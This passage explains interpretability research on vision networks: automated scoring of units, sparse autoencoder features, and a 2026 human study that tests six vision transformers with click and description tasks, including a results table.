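The researchers used the program to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Networks that classified photographs more accurately tended to have less interpretable units. The program probably shares some weaknesses of the task it imitates, including the shortcut of rejecting a photograph because it resembles the weakly activating ones. It also cannot distinguish a unit that responds to a bird from one that responds to the branch the bird is sitting on.

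An automatic measure needs this kind of comparison with people because its results can differ from theirs, as Biessmann and Refiano had shown in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019). They masked images according to three explanation methods and compared how well people and a network could still label them. The choice of method made a clear difference for people but not for the network, and the gradient method, which was the worst for people, was sometimes the best for the network.

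Other programs score different properties of the example images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and whether they contain several unrelated themes, and compares such measures with human ratings. For language models, researchers commonly automate the explanation too. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), one language model describes what activates a feature, and a scoring step then measures how well the description predicts the feature's behaviour. This scoring penalizes fluent descriptions that predict badly, which the naming tasks for synthetic images do not do.

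### Pointing and describing

In 2026, Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks to prevent participants from finding the answer by ruling out a wrong one. In the first, participants study the pictures for a feature and then click on the place in a new photograph where they think it occurs. In the second, they describe the feature in their own words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

Colin and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. The researchers hoped that each feature would stand for one concept, since single units often respond to several. This partly returns to the question Szegedy and colleagues had raised about whether single units are the right thing to look at.

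To score a click, Colin and colleagues use a heatmap that shows how strongly each area of the photograph contributes to the feature. They rescale the result so that 0.5 corresponds to the average value of the heatmap. Suppose that 80 per cent of the pixels lie below the average, and a participant clicks on a pixel that is higher than 90 per cent of the others. The score is

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.75

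Without the rescaling, features that occupy a small area and features spread over the whole photograph would have different scores for the same skill.

The study covered six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled photographs, and four were foundation models, which are trained on very large image collections and serve as a starting point for many tasks. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. The table shows the click scores multiplied by 100.

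| Network | Type | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Foundation model | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation model | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Foundation model | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation model | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

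All four foundation models scored lower on both tasks than ViT-B, which is about the same size. Features confined to a small area were easier to understand than features spread over an image. A network's performance on other tasks did not significantly predict its scores, though a comparison of six networks can detect only very strong relationships.

Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though it had the lowest click score and the least agreement between descriptions. Their confidence that they understood its features was therefore a poor guide to whether they could find those features in a new photograph. Researchers who judged a method by how interpretable its pictures seemed to them relied on a similar feeling, without a measurement like the click score to check it against.

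The click task depends on accurate heatmaps, so Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks using heatmaps made by a different method, and the networks ranked in broadly the same order. They scored each written description by how well it matched small pieces of the photographs that most activated the feature, and called this score plausibility. A description can match every piece and still be wrong about what activates the feature.

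Participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO together with nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps for those photographs. This follows the advice to combine synthetic images with other methods, but we can't tell from the scores how much the synthetic image contributed. The experiment could have measured this by leaving the synthetic image out for half the participants.
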